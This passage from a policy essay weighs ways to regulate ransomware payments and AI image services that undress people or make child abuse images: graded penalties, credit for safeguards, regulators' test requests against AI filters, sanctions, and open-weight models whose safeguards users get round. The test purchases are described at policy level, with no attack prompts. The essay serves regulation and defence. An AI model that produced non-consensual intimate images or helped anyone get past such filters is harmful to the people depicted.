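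In July 2025 the government said that nearly three-quarters of respondents to its consultation supported the ban and that it would go ahead. The ban needs legislation, but the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which ministers introduced that November, did not include it.

Banning hospitals from paying ransoms may not deter attacks, even though a hospital that can never pay is in theory not worth attacking. Critics usually object that attackers do not study local law, and simple arithmetic suggests they have little reason to. Suppose 15 per cent of victims, close to the rate in LockBit's leaked records, pay $1 million each. An average attack then brings in $150,000. If British public bodies make up 2 per cent of victims and all stop paying, the average falls to $147,000, a drop that an affiliate who buys access to whatever networks are for sale would hardly notice.

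However, ransomware groups can learn local rules when breaking them has serious consequences, as their rule against attacking former Soviet states shows. But a British public body can look much like a private company until the attacker has read its files. A ban on all ransom payments in Britain would be simpler for attackers to understand. It would also force private companies without working backups to choose between breaking the law and closing.

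The narrower ban also has drawbacks. Some victims might pay secretly through a consultant, so the police would know less about attacks. Attackers could still sell stolen patient records, which would give them some reason to target hospitals that cannot pay. And a hospital without backups would lose its fastest possible way to recover, although the Düsseldorf attack showed that services may take weeks to restore even with a decryption key.

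Damaging a ransomware group's credibility can reduce ransom payments without banning them. After police exposed LockBit's broken promises, the share of its victims who paid appears to have fallen steeply. But police have to get into a group's systems to do this, and they rarely can. A payment ban applies to every group at once, but only to victims in one country.

### Graded penalties and credit for working safeguards

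The EU ban does not quite meet Stigler's condition that a worse act must carry a heavier penalty. It sets the same maximum fine for sexual images of adults made without consent and for child sexual abuse material, so an undressing site that already risks the maximum for images of adults faces no higher one if it also accepts pictures of children. Authorities can consider the gravity of an offence when they set a fine, and criminal law adds prison sentences for sexual images of children. Still, a higher maximum for child sexual abuse material would make the difference clearer to operators.

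American law raises the maximum sentence for publishing intimate images from two years to three if they show a minor rather than an adult. British ministers announced a maximum of five years for supplying AI tools that make child sexual abuse images, compared with three for undressing tools. In August, the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still marked the offence covering child abuse image tools as not yet in force, two months after the undressing tool offence had taken effect. Older laws against making child sexual abuse images applied throughout.

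Graded penalties give operators a reason to avoid the worst uses. Regulators could also reduce penalties for operators who adopt safeguards against those uses, but operators might get the reduction for a rule they do not enforce.

Suppose a regulator lowers an operator's expected penalties by C if it has a rule against some use. An operator that only states the rule receives C, keeps the revenue r, and saves e, the cost of enforcement. Now suppose that the regulator discovers the pretence with probability a, takes back C and adds a penalty F. Enforcing the rule is the better choice when

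a(C + F) > r + e

Without any checks, a is zero and a paper rule is always more profitable than an enforced one, so the regulator reduces the penalty and gets nothing in return. With the small use from the earlier example, r + e is 6,000. If C is 10,000 and F is 20,000, the operator is better off enforcing its rule once the chance of discovery exceeds 20 per cent. With the larger use, r + e is 61,000, and even certain discovery would not be enough. Credit for safeguards can therefore persuade the operator of a general chatbot to block sexual images of real people, but it will not persuade the operator of an undressing site to check consent.

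The British defence requires the accused to prove what they did, and the EU's rule on adequate safeguards requires measures that demonstrably work, so neither gives credit for wording alone. Consumer law can supply the additional penalty F when a company advertises a safeguard it does not have. Credit should still depend on results, not on the length of the published rules.

### Test purchases and audits

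The simplest way to check whether a rule is enforced is to try to break it, as Reuters reporters did with Grok and the Dutch foundation Offlimits did with ten undressing sites. Regulators could do the same regularly, using ordinary accounts that the operator cannot recognise as theirs.

The worse a filter is, the fewer tests are needed to expose it. If it lets through a share s of forbidden requests, the chance that n independent tests catch at least one failure is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. When half the requests succeed, five tests have about a 97 per cent chance of catching a failure. When one in ten succeeds, 29 tests are needed for a 95 per cent chance, and when one in a hundred does, 299. A few tests can therefore expose a rule that is barely enforced, but measuring a fairly good filter takes more work.

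No filter is perfect, so regulators also need to decide how many failures they will accept. If they punished a single failure, operators would have little reason to improve a filter from poor to good. A published threshold would avoid this, though operators could tune their systems to pass the regulators' tests. Regulators can make that harder by varying the test requests and the accounts that send them.

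Testing for the worst harms is legally risky, because someone who checks whether a site will undress a child may end up with an illegal image, even if the child is invented. The British Act protects Ofcom's staff and people who assist Ofcom from prosecution for making or supplying an undressing tool as part of their work. The EU regulation allows tests of whether systems produce child sexual abuse material where national law provides a defence. Charities and journalists have done most of the published testing of undressing sites and Grok, so regulators should consider formally authorising them.

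US regulators face a constitutional problem if they order companies to search users' files. In September 2025 the FTC settled with Aylo, which owns Pornhub, over its failure to block child sexual abuse material. Pfefferkorn, the Stanford researcher who commented on San Francisco's lawsuit, warned in Techdirt's *The Trump FTC's War On Porn* (2025) that the settlement would help accused offenders go free. US courts accept evidence that a company found through a voluntary search, but if the government required the search, a defendant can argue that it needed a warrant. Testing what a service will produce largely avoids this problem, because testers examine only the replies to their own requests.

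### Naming, sanctions and warnings to users

Naming works best against anonymous operators who live where police can arrest them, such as WormGPT's seller. It did not stop LockBit's leader, who was apparently safe in Russia. Publicity about WormGPT itself brought in customers, so there is a case for identifying the people behind a service while saying little about where to find it. According to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026), the FTC did not publicly identify the 12 undressing sites it warned, which avoided advertising them but also spared their owners embarrassment.

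Grey-market operators often trade through registered companies and need ordinary suppliers, so lawsuits like San Francisco's and personal liability for directors suit them better than sanctions. Sanctions are mainly useful against operators whom police cannot arrest but who still need Western suppliers, such as the Russian hosting companies. Governments usually sanction a whole company, so a host such as Aeza has little to gain by dropping only its worst customers. Sanctions could encourage partial restrictions if governments said in advance which changes would get a company removed from the list, then tested whether the changes were real. A government might reasonably refuse to make that offer to a company that serves ransomware groups.

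Large companies such as X are already publicly known and have other products to protect. For them, published findings, large fines and deadlines for fixing particular faults make more sense than exposing who runs the service. X corrected its age checks after Ofcom raised the problem.

Warnings to users reduce an operator's revenue without requiring anyone to find the operator. They suit services with many casual customers who may not know that they are breaking the law. British search adverts about booters seem to have worked, but perhaps only while they were running. A similar campaign about undressing apps could now warn users that it is an offence to create intimate images without consent or to ask someone else to create them. The government brought that offence into force early in 2026, after the scandal over Grok, according to Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images*. Many of the apps'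 users are teenagers, so warnings are probably a better first response than prosecutions.

### Models that people run themselves

None of these measures can remove an open-weight model from people's computers, so pressure on operators restricts services but leaves people able to make the images. The EU regulation addresses this mainly at release. The test is whether a model can produce forbidden images without significant technical modification, so a developer cannot ignore misuse that anyone could manage in a few minutes. If users later get round the safeguards, the developer must take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the model, and the regulation specifically mentions open-source releases. A company can update a chatbot on its own servers overnight, but users who have downloaded a model can decline a new version.

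The AI Act also barely covers private use. Its definition of a deployer, the legal term for someone who uses an AI system, excludes people who do so for personal, non-professional purposes. Criminal laws such as the British offence of creating intimate images can still apply to them, but police will rarely learn what someone has made at home unless that person shares it.

How much this matters depends on how many people would bother to run a model themselves. Recent evidence suggests that casual users care a great deal about convenience. The ten undressing sites in the EU study drew 38 million visits in one month, although free models had been available for years. Köver (2026) explains in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that a new customer typically needs only an email address and an ordinary portrait, and gets the first few pictures free. Running a model at home usually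 takes a suitable computer, some patience and a search for the right files. Hughes and colleagues found that even members of criminal forums had mostly gone back to ordinary coding assistants by July 2026.

However, people downloaded Civitai's celebrity models millions of times before the site banned them. Downloads are not the same as users, and some were for harmless pictures, but they show that a sizeable group will take the extra steps. No published study has followed the customers of a closed undressing site to record how many moved to another site, ran a model privately or gave up, so estimates of what regulation can achieve rest on indirect evidence.

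If users move to private models, some abuse could also get worse. A hosted service can block pictures of children, keep records for the police and ban customers, whereas a private model does none of this unless its user wants it to. This is a serious reason to preserve working safeguards on general services such as Grok, but a weak reason to avoid acting against undressing sites, since most of those that Offlimits tested did not refuse pictures of children.
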